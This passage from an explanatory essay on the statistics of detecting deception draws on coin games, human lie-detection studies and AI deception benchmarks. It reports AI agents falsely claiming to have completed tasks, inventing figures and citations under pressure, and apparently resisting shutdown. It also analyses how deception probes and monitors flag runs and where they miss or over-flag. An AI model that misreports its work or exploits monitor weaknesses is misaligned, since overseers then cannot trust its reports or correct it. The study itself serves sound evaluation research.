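Long streaks are a weak basis for suspicion because a long record almost always contains some. In 10,000 tosses, an honest player's longest run of wins is typically about twelve. Wald's sequential test would flag her if those twelve wins were her whole record. A chess player with an independent 90% chance of winning each game can expect a longest winning streak of about 70 in 10,000 games.

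### When one suspicious item is enough

Some monitoring systems flag a whole record if any one turn looks suspicious. If an honest agent triggers the alarm on 2% of turns and the turns are independent, its chance of completing n turns without an alarm is 0.98^n. For 50 turns this is 36%, so the system flags 64% of honest 50-turn records.

Suppose a deceptive agent triggers the same alarm on 10% of its turns. The table compares flagging a record for any suspicious turn with flagging it only if the number of suspicious turns reaches a threshold. The threshold is the lowest count that keeps the false positive rate under 2%.

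| Turns in the record | Any suspicious turn: honest and deceptive agents flagged | Count needed | Counting: honest and deceptive agents flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 28% and 81% | 3 | 0.4% and 21% |
| 50 | 64% and 99% | 4 | 1.8% and 75% |
| 200 | 98% and nearly 100% | 10 | 0.7% and over 99% |

With the first rule, longer observation makes a flag less informative. A flag has a likelihood ratio of 5 after one turn, about 3 after 16, 1.6 after 50 and barely more than 1 after 200, by which time nearly everyone has a flag. With the second rule, the likelihood ratio rises from about 42 after 50 turns to about 130 after 200.

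Counting works better because it also uses the turns that looked innocent. Each suspicious turn adds 1.61 to the log-odds of deception and each innocent one subtracts 0.085, so about 19 innocent turns cancel one suspicious turn. An honest agent is 13 times as likely as a deceptive one to produce a 50-turn record with a single suspicious turn, but the first rule would still flag that record.

Adding up evidence in this way assumes that a deceptive agent misbehaves at a steady rate. If it lies exactly once, at a turn that the observer cannot predict, and otherwise behaves like an honest agent, the likelihood ratio of the record is the average of the ratios of the individual turns:

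ratio for the record = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ)/n,

where rᵢ is how much more probable turn i is if it contains the lie. One turn with a ratio of 1,000 among 49 turns with a ratio of 1 gives about 21 for the record. Among 499 such turns, it gives only 3. Here, a single very suspicious turn can justify a flag, but the observer has to demand more of it as the record grows, because she has looked in more places.

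### A detector that uses the highest score

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI agents, shows how hard this kind of detector is to interpret. It gave nine language models everyday tasks in simulated apps, such as returning a purchase or clearing out an inbox, and added pressures such as conflicting instructions or corrupted files. A language model then judged each agent's reports against a log of what had happened. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro reported that it had deleted all the eligible email threads when it had deleted none.

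The researchers replayed these runs through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained probes on its internal activity. A probe is a simple classifier, and each one here scores every token of the agent's text for signs of a particular kind of deception. A run's score is the highest score of any token in it, so a single suspicious token can be enough to flag the whole run.

The probe for falsification, meaning explicit false claims, detected 56.8% of the 37 falsifying runs at a threshold with a 2% false positive rate per neutral turn. At a 1% false positive rate, it detected 18.9%. These figures are imprecise because there were so few runs. The 95% Wilson interval for the 56.8% figure is 41% to 71%.

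The 56.8% is a share of runs and the 2% is a share of turns, so dividing one by the other, which gives 28, does not produce a likelihood ratio. Runs in the benchmark averaged 16 turns. If false alarms were independent and occurred on 2% of turns, about 28% of honest 16-turn runs would contain at least one, and the likelihood ratio of a flag would be about 2. If false alarms tend to occur together in the same few runs, the ratio would be higher.

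The probe's published AUROC of 0.979 can narrow this down. It appears to refer to whole runs. If so, a randomly chosen falsifying run scored higher than a randomly chosen other run 97.9% of the time. At the 2% threshold, 43.2% of falsifying runs scored too low to be detected, and any wrongly flagged run must have scored higher than all of them. If f is the share of other runs wrongly flagged, f × 43.2% therefore cannot exceed the remaining 2.1%, so f is about 5% or less and the likelihood ratio is about 12 or more. This also suggests that false alarms were not independent from turn to turn, unless the neutral turns used to set the threshold came from different runs.

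Combining detectors created more opportunities for false alarms. Zhang and colleagues also trained probes for concealment and for evasive wording, and tested a detector that raised an alarm if any of the three probes passed its threshold. At the 2% level, it found 35.9% of the 39 deceptive runs, a smaller share than the falsification probe found of its own targets. This is probably partly because each probe needs a stricter threshold when any one of them can trigger an alarm.

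The probability that a flagged run contains falsification also depends on how often the model falsifies. The judge found falsification in 7 of 405 runs by GPT-6 Astra and in 90 of 459 by Gemini 3.1 Pro. With a likelihood ratio of 12, a flag would raise the probability of falsification to about 17% for GPT-6 Astra and 75% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This assumes that the probe works equally well on both models, but the experiment tested the probes only on runs by Gemini models.

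Longer runs did not consistently contain more deception. When the researchers limited their access to services, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and two other models produced especially long runs, but relatively few of these were deceptive. A detector that uses the highest score in each run would tend to flag such models more often simply because they took more turns.

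## What studies of human observers and liars show about length

An observer can calculate how much evidence each toss supplies in the coin game, but not how much a minute of someone talking supplies. Psychologists have therefore shown people recordings of different lengths, asked them who was lying, and compared their answers with the truth. Most of these experiments concern a single statement, and longer recordings have improved accuracy surprisingly little. However, studies that count the same people's lies over many days suggest that a week of counts reveals much more about a person than a day does.

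### Thin slices

In *Thin Slices of Expressive Behavior as Predictors of Interpersonal Consequences*, Ambady and Rosenthal (1992) combined 38 results from studies in which people saw or heard no more than five minutes of someone's behaviour and then rated that person. They compared the ratings with an outside standard, such as whether a speaker was lying or how supervisors rated a therapist. The average correlation was 0.39, on a scale where 0 means the ratings were useless and 1 means they were perfect.

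The table shows the average correlation for each length of observation, with the number of results in brackets.

| Length observed | All results | Deception only |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30 seconds | 0.33 (7) | 0.27 (2) |
| 30–60 seconds | 0.44 (7) | 0.36 (2) |
| 1–2 minutes | 0.39 (16) | 0.30 (7) |
| 2–3 minutes | 0.24 (1) | 0.24 (1) |
| 3–4 minutes | 0.39 (3) | 0.39 (3) |
| 4–5 minutes | 0.45 (4) | 0.26 (1) |

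Ambady and Rosenthal found no significant trend with clip length in either column. They suggested that the extra information in longer clips might be redundant or even counterproductive.

Only two of the deception results used clips of under 30 seconds and only one used clips of more than four minutes, so the analysis could easily have missed a real trend. Ambady and Rosenthal also compared their deception results with two earlier reviews, which mostly covered longer clips. When judges could see the speaker's face and body and hear the words, the correlation was 0.24 for the short clips, and 0.32 and 0.45 in the two reviews. The differences were not statistically significant, but both favour longer clips.

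The correlations are based on ratings pooled across a panel of judges, with a median of 37 per study. Pooling cancels out much of the judges' individual error, so a single observer would probably do worse.

Murphy and Hall (2021) argue in *Capturing Behavior in Small Doses* that comparing different studies is a poor way to test the effect of length. A study with 20-second clips may also have used different speakers, lies and judges from a study with four-minute clips. If the lies in the shorter clips happened to be easier to detect, this would hide any benefit of watching for longer. They make the same criticism of a 2008 meta-analysis by Hall and colleagues, which found no trend across exposures from under a second to 45 minutes.

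A fairer test keeps the speakers the same and changes only the length. Murphy and Hall review several such experiments on judging personality. In one, judgements of extraversion and conscientiousness became more accurate as clips grew from five seconds to five minutes, although judgements from five-second clips already beat chance on four of the five traits tested. In another, clips of 25 to 30 minutes produced better judgements than clips of 5 to 10 minutes. In a third, people who spent three hours with a woman judged her personality no better than people who spent 50 minutes with her. More time can help, but the gains seem to stop after a point. Lying may be harder to judge than personality, since a liar is usually trying to hide what the observer wants to know.

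### Varying the length of a lie

In the master's thesis *The impact of thin(ner) slicing on deception detection*, Villeneuve randomly assigned 262 observers to seven groups. Six groups saw clips of 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 or 30 seconds, and the seventh saw full-length clips. Each observer judged 12 speakers. The groups did not differ significantly in how well they told liars from truth-tellers, and Villeneuve concluded that researchers can be confident that choosing shorter or longer clips will not affect deception detection.

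That conclusion is too strong for an experiment of this size. Each group had about 37 observers on average. If an observer is right 54% of the time, her score over 12 speakers will vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points. A comparison of two such groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about nine points, such as 54% against 63%. It would detect a rise from 54% to 59% only about one time in three, even though that rise would more than double the observers' margin over guessing. The experiment makes a large benefit unlikely but does not rule out a modest one.

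Street (2013), in *Lie Detection*, found that a clip can be too short. In one experiment, speakers gave three answers each, and after every answer observers judged whether the speaker was lying. Forty-nine observers saw the full answers, which averaged about 40 seconds, and another 33 saw only the first eight seconds of each. Street measured accuracy on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

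| | After the first answer | After the second | After the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answers | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| First eight seconds of each | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.63 |

After seeing eight seconds of a speaker, observers detected deception with about chance accuracy. Observers who saw 24 seconds did as well as those who saw about two minutes.

In *Are intuitive responses more accurate at detecting deception than deliberative responses?*, Albrechtsen compared three five-second clips, meant to encourage intuitive judgement, with the full three-minute statement, and predicted that the clips would produce better judgements. The results suggested that intuitive judgement was more accurate. None of these experiments shows a clear benefit from watching a statement for more than about half a minute, but they are small, and none tested an hour-long interview.

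Longer exposure can change observers' verdicts without making them more accurate. In another of Street's experiments, 73 observers judged the same kind of three-part statement by sight, sound, or both. Between the first answer and the third, the share of lies they judged correctly rose from 43% to 48%, while the share of truths they judged correctly fell from 61% to 56%. They had become more willing to call people liars, but overall accuracy stayed at 52%, and the likelihood ratio of a "lie" verdict stayed at about 1.1.

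Street thinks a second answer gives observers something to compare with the first. People tend to see inconsistencies even where there are none, so more material to compare can make an honest speaker look worse.

The one sign that time helped came from the 27 observers who only heard the speakers. Their verdicts on the first answer were more accurate when that answer was longer. Observers who could both see and hear the speakers did not show this pattern. Street suggests that spoken clues take time to emerge, but he calls this explanation speculative.

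### Weak cues

The most likely explanation is that lies leave very little trace in how people look and sound. *Accuracy of deception judgments*, a meta-analysis by Bond and DePaulo (2006), found that 24,483 judges correctly identified 47% of lies and 61% of truths, for an overall accuracy of 54%. The likelihood ratio of about 1.2 calculated earlier for a "lie" verdict is based on these rates.

A "truth" verdict has a likelihood ratio of 0.53/0.61, or about 0.87. If a speaker is lying, an observer's verdict therefore changes the log-odds of lying by an average of

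0.47 × ln 1.205 + 0.53 × ln 0.869 ≈ 0.013.

This is a tenth of what one coin toss contributes when a player cheats at c = 0.5. Suppose the observer knows that a speaker either always lies or always tells the truth, and thinks the two equally likely. The observer would need about 220 statements on average to move from 50% to 95% confidence that the speaker is a liar, even if the verdicts were independent. If a liar lies in only one statement in ten, the number rises to about 22,000 under the square law for occasional cheating.

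The verdicts would probably not be independent. Some people look honest whether or not they are lying, and an observer who misjudges such a person once is likely to do so again.

If observers miss lies because they look for the wrong signs, they could learn more from each statement by looking for the right ones. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, tested this explanation against the alternative that statements contain little evidence of deception. They compared the behaviour that makes people seem deceptive with the behaviour that accompanies real deception.

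Across 153 samples, people tended to judge speakers as deceptive when the speakers seemed incompetent (a correlation of 0.59) or ambivalent (0.49). Eye contact was only weakly correlated with their judgments (−0.15), although people often say they rely on it. The cues that made someone seem deceptive largely matched the cues to real deception, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.72 in two analyses. Hartwig and Bond concluded that people rarely use the wrong cues, and that accuracy is limited mainly by how weak the cues are.

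Other evidence fits this conclusion. *Does Biasing Nonverbal Information Deteriorate* (2024) cites a review of 158 possible cues, which found that only a few were related to deception, most of them weakly. It also cites studies in which police officers and judges were no better than other people at detecting lies. If ordinary observers were missing strong cues, professionals with years of practice should do better.

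People can use a strong cue when they have one, but additional information can make them less accurate. Street describes an experiment by Bond and colleagues in which observers had a perfectly reliable clue to whether each speaker intended to deceive. The observers were right 97% of the time with the clue alone, but 76% of the time when they could also watch the speaker.

Hartwig and Bond recommend finding ways to make liars and truth-tellers behave more differently, instead of teaching observers what to look for. So an observer with another half hour would probably do better to ask questions whose answers she can check than to keep watching the speaker's manner.

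### Confidence and information

More information can make observers more confident without making them more accurate. In 1965, the psychologist Stuart Oskamp gave clinicians and students a man's case history in four instalments and asked them questions about him after each one. Their confidence rose with each instalment, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. The football forecasters described earlier showed a similar gap between confidence and accuracy.

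Oskamp's judges were not trying to detect lies, but confidence has almost no correlation with accuracy in lie detection (0.04, as noted earlier). A rise in confidence over a long interview is therefore poor evidence that the observer has learned anything from it.

Villeneuve's observers reported different levels of confidence about liars and truth-tellers only in the groups that saw five or ten seconds. The difference was in opposite directions in these two groups, and with seven groups to compare, chance could produce such a pattern. Even if the effect is real, an observer could not use her confidence to identify liars without knowing whether observers are more or less confident about liars at that length.

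Some observers also decide before they have most of the information. Murphy and Hall cite a study in which almost a third of hiring managers reported deciding within the first five minutes of an interview whether an applicant was suitable. The rest of the interview could do little to change these managers' judgments unless they were willing to reconsider.

### Counting lies over many days

Serota, Levine and Boster (2010), in *The Prevalence of Lying in America*, asked 1,000 US adults how many lies they had told in the past 24 hours. Sixty percent reported none, and about 5% told almost half of all the lies. Levine, in *A Few Prolific Liars*, lists later studies of the same pattern in South Korea and Japan.

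A one-day survey cannot show whether the people in that 5% always lie a lot or were having an unusual day. Serota, Levine and Tony Docan-Morgan therefore collected reports from 632 people over 91 days. The participants reported 116,366 lies, or about two per person per day. Averages like this do not describe most people, who report few or no lies on a given day, according to the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where Levine works. About three quarters of the participants consistently lied at a low rate.

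Stable differences between people accounted for about 58% of the variation in the number of lies, and changes from day to day accounted for the other 42%. Both explanations of the one-day survey were therefore partly right, since some people were prolific liars and people also lied more than usual on some days.

The 58% can serve as an estimate of the *reliability* of a one-day count, meaning the share of the differences between people's counts that reflects lasting differences between the people. Averaging over several days makes the count more reliable, because good and bad days partly cancel out. If each day's departure from a person's average is independent of the others, the reliability of an average over k days is

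0.58k / (1 + 0.58(k − 1)).

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which Murphy and Hall recommend for working out how many samples of behaviour a researcher should combine.

| Days counted | Reliability of the average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.73 |
| 7 | 0.91 |
| 14 | 0.95 |
| 30 | 0.98 |
| 91 | 0.99 |

Most of the improvement comes in the first week. If bad days tend to cluster, for example during a stressful week at work, the observer will learn less from seven days in a row than the table suggests.

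High reliability here means the average separates people well overall. Because a few prolific liars account for much of the variation, the figure probably reflects how well a week's count separates them from everyone else. It may be less informative about how well the count ranks the many people who seldom lie.

Participants in these studies reported their own lies, which could distort the 58% in either direction. If one participant counts every polite exaggeration as a lie for three months while another counts only serious falsehoods, their different standards will look like a stable difference in honesty. Forgetting to record lies on busy days would have the opposite effect by adding day-to-day variation. People who want to hide their lying may also leave out the lies that matter most.

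Participants classed almost 90% of their lies as little white lies. Someone with a high count therefore often tells small lies, but would not necessarily deceive an employer or commit fraud.

### Checked lies and suspected lies

The people who kept the diaries also counted their own lies, and an outside observer usually lacks such a count. Without it, observing many more occasions may still reveal little. In the diary study, lies made up about 7% of all communication. Suppose a speaker lies in half of her statements, and an observer considers it equally likely that she lies at that rate or at the 7% rate.

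If the observer can check each statement against the facts, she needs about five independent statements on average to become 95% sure that the speaker is the frequent liar. If she relies on her impressions and is as accurate as Bond and DePaulo's judges, she needs about 1,200. At that accuracy, she would call 43% of the frequent liar's statements lies, compared with 40% of the other speaker's.

An observer who has established how often someone lies can use that rate to judge the person's next statement. Serota and Levine (2014) note that the share of lies varies little among everyday liars but can be very different for prolific ones. Before hearing the next statement, the observer should put the probability of a lie at 7% for a typical speaker and 50% for the frequent liar in the example. If the statement then sounds like a lie to her, the probabilities rise only to about 8% and 55%.

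## When observations share a source of error

An observer who misreads a speaker's manner once will probably misread it again, so the 1,200 impressions she needed to tell a frequent liar from a typical speaker provide less evidence than 1,200 independent ones. How much less depends on how strongly her impressions are correlated.

### The effective number of observations

Let each of n observations have variance σ², and let ρ be the correlation between any two of them. The variance of their average is

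σ²/n × (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

If the observations were independent, ρ would be zero and the variance would be σ²/n. The *effective number of observations* is the number of independent observations whose average would be equally precise:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

If observations have a correlation of ρ = 0.1, then 100 of them count as about 9 independent observations. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, so at this correlation it never exceeds 10.

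| Observations | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.0 |
| No limit | 100 | 10 | 2 |

Even a tiny correlation between observations can make a long test impossible. If the observer's impressions of one speaker correlate at only 0.001, they can never be equivalent to more than 1,000 independent impressions, however many she collects, so she can't complete a test that needs 1,200 independent ones.

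The formula assumes the same correlation between every pair of observations, but correlation often fades as observations get further apart in time. If it is r between neighbours, r² between observations two steps apart, and so on, a long record of n observations counts as about n(1 − r)/(1 + r) independent observations. At r = 0.5 that is a third of the record, and this number keeps growing without limit as the record gets longer.

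### Disposition and shared error

Correlation between observations can also come from the very thing the observer wants to measure. In the diary study, stable differences between people made up 58% of the variation in daily lies, so one person's counts on different days correlate at about 0.58. By the formula, 91 days from one person count as fewer than two observations when estimating the population's average rate of lying, but they measure that person's own rate almost perfectly.

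An observer judging an individual should use only the correlation between observations that would remain among agents with the same disposition, such as honest players. This correlation comes from other things the observations share, including the situation, the judge and the measuring instrument.

Suppose players in the coin game bring their own slightly uneven coins, which win 50% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Among honest players, two tosses of the same coin have a correlation of 0.05²/0.25, or 0.01. A thousand tosses of one coin are therefore equivalent to only 91 independent tosses, and no record, however long, is equivalent to more than 100. The standard deviation of an honest player's estimated cheat rate never falls below 0.1, so a player who cheats at c = 0.1 will differ from the honest average by only about one standard deviation, however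 long she plays.

### When one lie leads to the next

Observations can also be linked because one lie can affect later ones. Reeck and Ariely, in *Dishonest behavior can transition to continuous ethical transgressions* (2025), asked 36 students to say, 100 times, which side of a box held more dots. The students earned 5 cents for answering "right" and half a cent for "left", whether or not the answer was correct. The left side had more dots in 52 of the rounds, so an honest answer in those rounds earned less than a lie.

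Nineteen of the students (53%) ended up cheating continuously, which Reeck and Ariely defined as giving the better-paid answer in the last tenth of the tempting rounds and in every round between them. On average, this run began at round 41. These students' average answer time in the tempting rounds also fell from 0.66 to 0.39 seconds, which suggests that they had stopped making a fresh decision each time. If so, sixty identical answers in such a run reflect one decision, and an observer who counts them as sixty separate lies will overstate her evidence about how the student behaves elsewhere.

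A person's early record may not predict the switch. In this experiment, the students who later switched had lied in 29% of the tempting rounds before switching, compared with 23% for the others, a difference that chance could explain. In a second experiment with 78 students, the gap was much clearer, at 47% against 18%.

The share who switched varied widely with the set-up. It was 19% in the second experiment and, in a third, 45% among participants who saw their running earnings and 10% among those who saw a running count of their "left" and "right" answers. Reeck and Ariely also found continuous cheating in data that three other teams had collected for different purposes. They did these re-analyses themselves, so the results are not an independent replication.

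The evidence that people switch is better than the evidence that earlier lies cause the switch. Some participants cheated from the first round, which looks more like a stable disposition. Someone who lies in a steady 80% of tempting rounds can also meet the definition, because by chance she would have an unbroken final run about a quarter of the time, though usually a short one. The re-analysis of one team's data comes closest to a causal test. It found that 26% of people cheated continuously when opportunities to cheat increased gradually, compared with 7% when the opportunities came only in the last five rounds. But the first group also had longer to learn that lying paid and went unpunished.

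A change of circumstances can end a streak of cheating. In another team's experiment, the same 25 people advised someone on the number of pennies in a jar under different payment rules. Thirteen of them cheated continuously when exaggerating paid them at the other person's expense, but only two did when exaggerating cost them money. Splitting a record between several settings therefore gives an observer more independent evidence than recording a single long session.

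### Twenty runs of one scenario

Researchers who test AI systems can repeat a situation exactly, which makes shared error easy to overlook. *LH-Deception* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 language models on 14 linked consulting tasks for a fictional start-up. A second model supervised the work and allowed up to three attempts at each task. On average, half the tasks came with a stressful event, such as investors threatening to withdraw $500,000. A third model, the auditor, then read the whole history and marked each interaction as deceptive or not.

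Each model did 20 runs. Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest rate of deception, at 21% (standard error about 3 percentage points), and DeepSeek V3-0324 had the highest, at 79% (about 2 points). The paper is unclear about how much the runs differed. One passage describes a single random seed, which would make all 20 runs replay the same events, while another describes a set of seeds. Either way, every run used the same tasks, supervisor and auditor.

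The standard errors indicate how far a model's average would probably move in another 20 runs of this test, but not how far it would move in a different scenario. When Xu and colleagues replaced the consulting tasks with activity planning, the rate rose from 31% to 56% for o4-mini, from 41% to 62% for o3, and from 64% to 89% for GPT-4o. Each rise was at least six times the model's original standard error.

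The three models ranked in the same order in both scenarios, although this would happen by chance one time in six. Comparisons between models may well generalise better than the rates themselves, because an especially tempting event affects all the models. This advantage is smaller if the event affects some models more than others.

Interactions within a run are also related. Xu and colleagues describe "chains of deception", in which a small lapse leads to a larger one. In one example, Qwen3-235B relied on files from earlier tasks without saying so, and the supervisor praised the work. On the next task, the model attributed a figure of 33% to a file that did not contain it.

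The published standard errors give a rough idea of how much such links matter. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, they imply that the rate of deception varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points. Runs of five independent interactions would vary about that much, but each run had at least 14. For o4-mini, the same calculation gives about 20 independent interactions per run, so any correlation was much weaker. Xu and colleagues avoid overstating their precision by calculating these standard errors from whole runs.

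Models with longer runs tended to have higher rates of deception, with a correlation of 0.72. Xu and colleagues suggest that weaker models need more attempts and are more likely to resort to deception. Deception could also lengthen the runs, because the supervisor had instructions to reject work in which it found serious deception.

The shared auditor is another possible source of error. It marked 51% of GPT-4o's interactions as deceptive when it saw only the step after each event, and 64% when it saw the full history. Xu and colleagues interpret the extra cases as deception visible only in a longer context. But an auditor with more text also has more chances to find an apparent contradiction, and the difference between the two rates is consistent with either explanation.

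### How a small chance of a fault caps the evidence

Even a rare fault can limit how convincing a record becomes. Suppose 1% of honest players unknowingly hold a coin with two winning sides. A constant liar reports ten wins in ten tosses with certainty. An honest player does so with probability

0.99 × (1/2)^10 + 0.01 ≈ 0.011.

The likelihood ratio is therefore about 91, whereas it would be 1,024 if every coin were fair.

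| Straight wins | Ratio if every coin is fair | Ratio if 1% of honest players hold a faulty coin |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 24 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 91 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 99.99 |
| No limit | No limit | 100 |

After ten wins, more flips of the same coin add almost no information. If one player in a hundred is a constant liar, no run of wins can raise the probability that a given player is lying above about 50%. Reaching 99% from that base rate takes a likelihood ratio of 9,801, which is possible only if fewer than one honest player in 9,801 has a faulty coin.

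A record can even become less convincing as it grows longer. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) analyse a police line-up in which several witnesses separately try to identify the culprit. Based on an eyewitness experiment, they assume that each witness identifies a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13.3% of the time. They also assume that a small share of line-ups are biased, perhaps because the suspect looks different from everyone else. In a biased line-up, each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time, whether or not the suspect is guilty.

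The table gives the probability of guilt when every witness picks the suspect, starting from 50%.

| Witnesses | No biased line-ups | 1 in 10,000 biased | 1 in 100 biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.6% | 79.6% | 78.8% |
| 3 | 98.3% | 98.3% | 93.8% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 99.7% | 88.0% |
| 10 | Over 99.99% | 97.7% | 58.5% |
| 13 | Over 99.99% | 90.0% | 51.9% |

If one line-up in a hundred is biased, confidence in the suspect's guilt peaks when three witnesses agree and never reaches 95%. Witnesses often fail to recognise even a guilty suspect, so in a fair line-up 13 witnesses would all pick him only about once in 5,000 times if he were guilty, and far less often if he were innocent. Such agreement is much more likely in a biased line-up, so the probability that the line-up was biased rises from 1% to 96%. The witnesses' choices in a biased line-up provide no evidence about guilt.

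Some disagreement among the witnesses would be more convincing than unanimity. If seven of the 13 picked the suspect, the probability of guilt would be 99.7%, because six witnesses would rarely fail to pick the suspect if the line-up were biased.

Gunn and colleagues connect this with a rule of ancient Jewish law under which a defendant went free if all the judges condemned him. They chose their fault rates for illustration, though they suspect the real rate of bias is higher than 1%. The result also depends on the bias being strong and affecting every witness. If witnesses in a biased line-up were still somewhat more likely to pick a guilty suspect, confidence would fall at first and then recover as more of them agreed.

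Gunn and colleagues find a similar limit in computing. A standard test for prime numbers wrongly accepts a composite number at most a quarter of the time, so 64 repetitions should reduce the chance of error to at most 2^−128. But they estimate that a memory fault has a chance of about 2.6 × 10^−13, over a month, of making the program accept every number. After about 21 repetitions, this fault is as likely to cause a wrong acceptance as the test itself, and further repetitions barely reduce the total chance of error.

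### Jaynes's rival explanations

The physicist E. T. Jaynes made a more general version of this argument in *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science* (2003). He discussed an experiment on extrasensory perception in which a woman guessed cards, with a one-in-five chance of being right each time. She was right 9,410 times in 37,100 attempts, when chance would give about 7,420. Luck is not a credible explanation for a gap of almost 26 standard deviations. Jaynes was still not convinced that she had psychic powers, because experimental error or deception by someone involved could also explain the result, and he considered these far more plausible to begin with.

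Suppose a woman guesses cards more accurately than chance would predict, and an observer initially gives psychic powers a probability of one in a billion and a trick or recording error one in a thousand. If both explanations predict the results equally well, a trick or error remains a million times more probable than psychic powers, however many cards she guesses. As the record grows, it rules out luck, and nearly all the probability luck loses goes to a trick or error. When a claim is implausible enough, more evidence of the same kind mainly makes the observer more suspicious of where the evidence came from.

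The same reasoning favours the accused when deception is unlikely to begin with. An employee who fails every polygraph test may well be anxious rather than a spy, since the same anxiety could cause every failure.

Jaynes also used this reasoning to explain why people can disagree more after seeing the same reports. Someone who trusts the source becomes more convinced of the claim, while someone who distrusts it becomes more convinced that the source is unreliable.

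### When the label is wrong

A long record gives a precise estimate of whatever the observer counted, which may not be deception. Suppose an AI model deceives in 5% of its answers. A judge flags 90% of the deceptive answers and, because it mistakes errors for lies, 10% of the others. It will flag 14% of answers on average. With 10,000 answers, the 95% interval around that figure is about 13.3% to 14.7%, far from the true rate of 5%.

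The choice of judge can matter more than the number of answers. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, re-scored the same set of language model answers for signs of misalignment, meaning harmful or unintended tendencies. The share judged misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on the judge and on whether a score exactly at the threshold counted.

Automated judges and people can agree on a label that is wrong. The DeceptionBench paper, which introduces a test of deception in language models, reports 97.1% agreement between its automated judge and human reviewers. Gupta and colleagues found that 18% of the test's scenario prompts lacked the information needed to establish the truth. On those prompts, the judge and the reviewers can agree even if both are guessing.

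Smith and colleagues argue that at least three other things can look like strategic deception. A model may have learned a reflex, it may be playing a role, or its prompt may have changed what it believes.

In one MASK scenario, the model plays a secret service agent who must decide whether to tell the President about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that everything was secure, but it wrote the answer like a scene from a novel, describing the agent's posture and voice. Smith and colleagues doubt that it was trying to deceive anyone. When they asked it who would write such prompts, it often suggested AI safety researchers. This answer is suggestive evidence at best, because a model may consider whether a scenario is realistic only when asked.

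In another test, the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model. Gemini usually kept claiming to be Qwen when questioned, whereas after a MASK scenario it almost always dropped its role when told that it could stop. They conclude that the Qwen prompt probably changed what Gemini believed about its identity. If so, its claim to be Qwen was false but sincere, and counting it as a lie would be a mistake however many times it was observed.

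The same doubts apply to the consulting test. Xu and colleagues told their auditor to report deception only if the model plausibly meant to mislead for advantage. In one run checked by a human expert, the auditor correctly treated an arithmetic slip as honest and a tenfold exaggeration backed by a false formula as deceptive. Across 155 interactions, its agreement with human reviewers was 0.73, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the researchers count false statements connected with a stressful event as strategic because the event gave the model a reason to lie. A model that invents figures whenever data are missing would make the same false statements without a reason to lie.

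Gupta and colleagues distinguish between evidence of what a model does, what effects its behaviour has, and why it behaves that way. More runs of the same test mainly strengthen the claim about what the model does. They acknowledge the objection that waiting for better evidence could be dangerous if the risks are severe. They reply that behavioural evidence can justify precautions such as closer monitoring, as long as researchers do not present it as proof of intent.

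### Changing what the observations share

An observer with a fixed number of observations can often learn more by varying the situation than by repeating it. With the uneven coins described earlier, 1,000 tosses of one coin are worth about 91 independent tosses. Tossing ten coins 100 times each gives the equivalent of about 500 in total, and tossing 1,000 coins once each gives the full 1,000. In an AI test, this means writing more scenarios and running each one fewer times. New scenarios take more effort than new runs, though, and running each scenario a few times still helps show how consistently a model behaves.

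Observing an agent in varied situations can also help to separate explanations, provided that the agent does not notice the test and behave differently because of it. The whining dog, for example, could be observed when its owner is plainly sceptical. Some researchers had concluded that language models resisted shutdown to preserve themselves. A later investigation, cited by Gupta and colleagues, found that much of this behaviour came from ambiguous instructions and the incentive to finish the task. Repeating the original experiment could not have revealed these causes.

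Using a second, separate instrument raises the limit that a possible fault places on the strength of the evidence. In the example where a faulty coin wins on both sides, twenty straight wins with one coin give a likelihood ratio of almost 100. Ten straight wins with each of two coins give about 8,300, because an honest player would need either luck or a faulty coin both times.

A second check adds much confidence only if its faults are independent of the first's. If a player gets two coins from the same box of faulty ones, the second coin adds little information. Two language models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes when judging an agent's behaviour, so a human reviewer or a log of what the agent did may be a better second check than another model.

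Observers can measure a judge's errors by giving it controls, which are cases whose correct label they already know. Let m be the share of answers that the judge flags, s the share of deceptive controls it flags, and f the share of honest controls it flags. The corrected rate of deception is

(m − f) / (s − f).

In the earlier example this is (0.14 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10), which gives the true rate of 5%.

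Honest controls should include cases that look deceptive. Gupta and colleagues tested two published deception probes on sarcasm, on a game in which the model had to give wrong answers, and on lines it recited or translated. The probes often flagged these honest cases. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a model on harmless but unusual text, such as unpopular tastes in art. A judge classed 5.9% of its coherent answers as misaligned, so a similar score from another model may have little to do with harmful training.

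Deceptive controls are harder to find. A model told to lie may only be following instructions, and Smith and colleagues argue that the field lacks examples of strategic deception that everyone can label with confidence. Researchers who train a model to lie still have to establish what it believes. Using a model's written reasoning as the label would miss deception that it does not write down. For people, a hidden record of the truth can supply both kinds of control, as the website that logged the real coin tosses did.

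The number of controls limits the precision of the corrected rate. If the observer estimates the 10% false positive rate from only 100 honest controls, that estimate has a standard error of 3 percentage points. The corrected rate of 5% then has a standard error of at least 3.6 points, even if she collects a million further answers from the model she is testing. She would do better to collect fewer of those answers and more controls.

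## Deceivers who adapt to being observed

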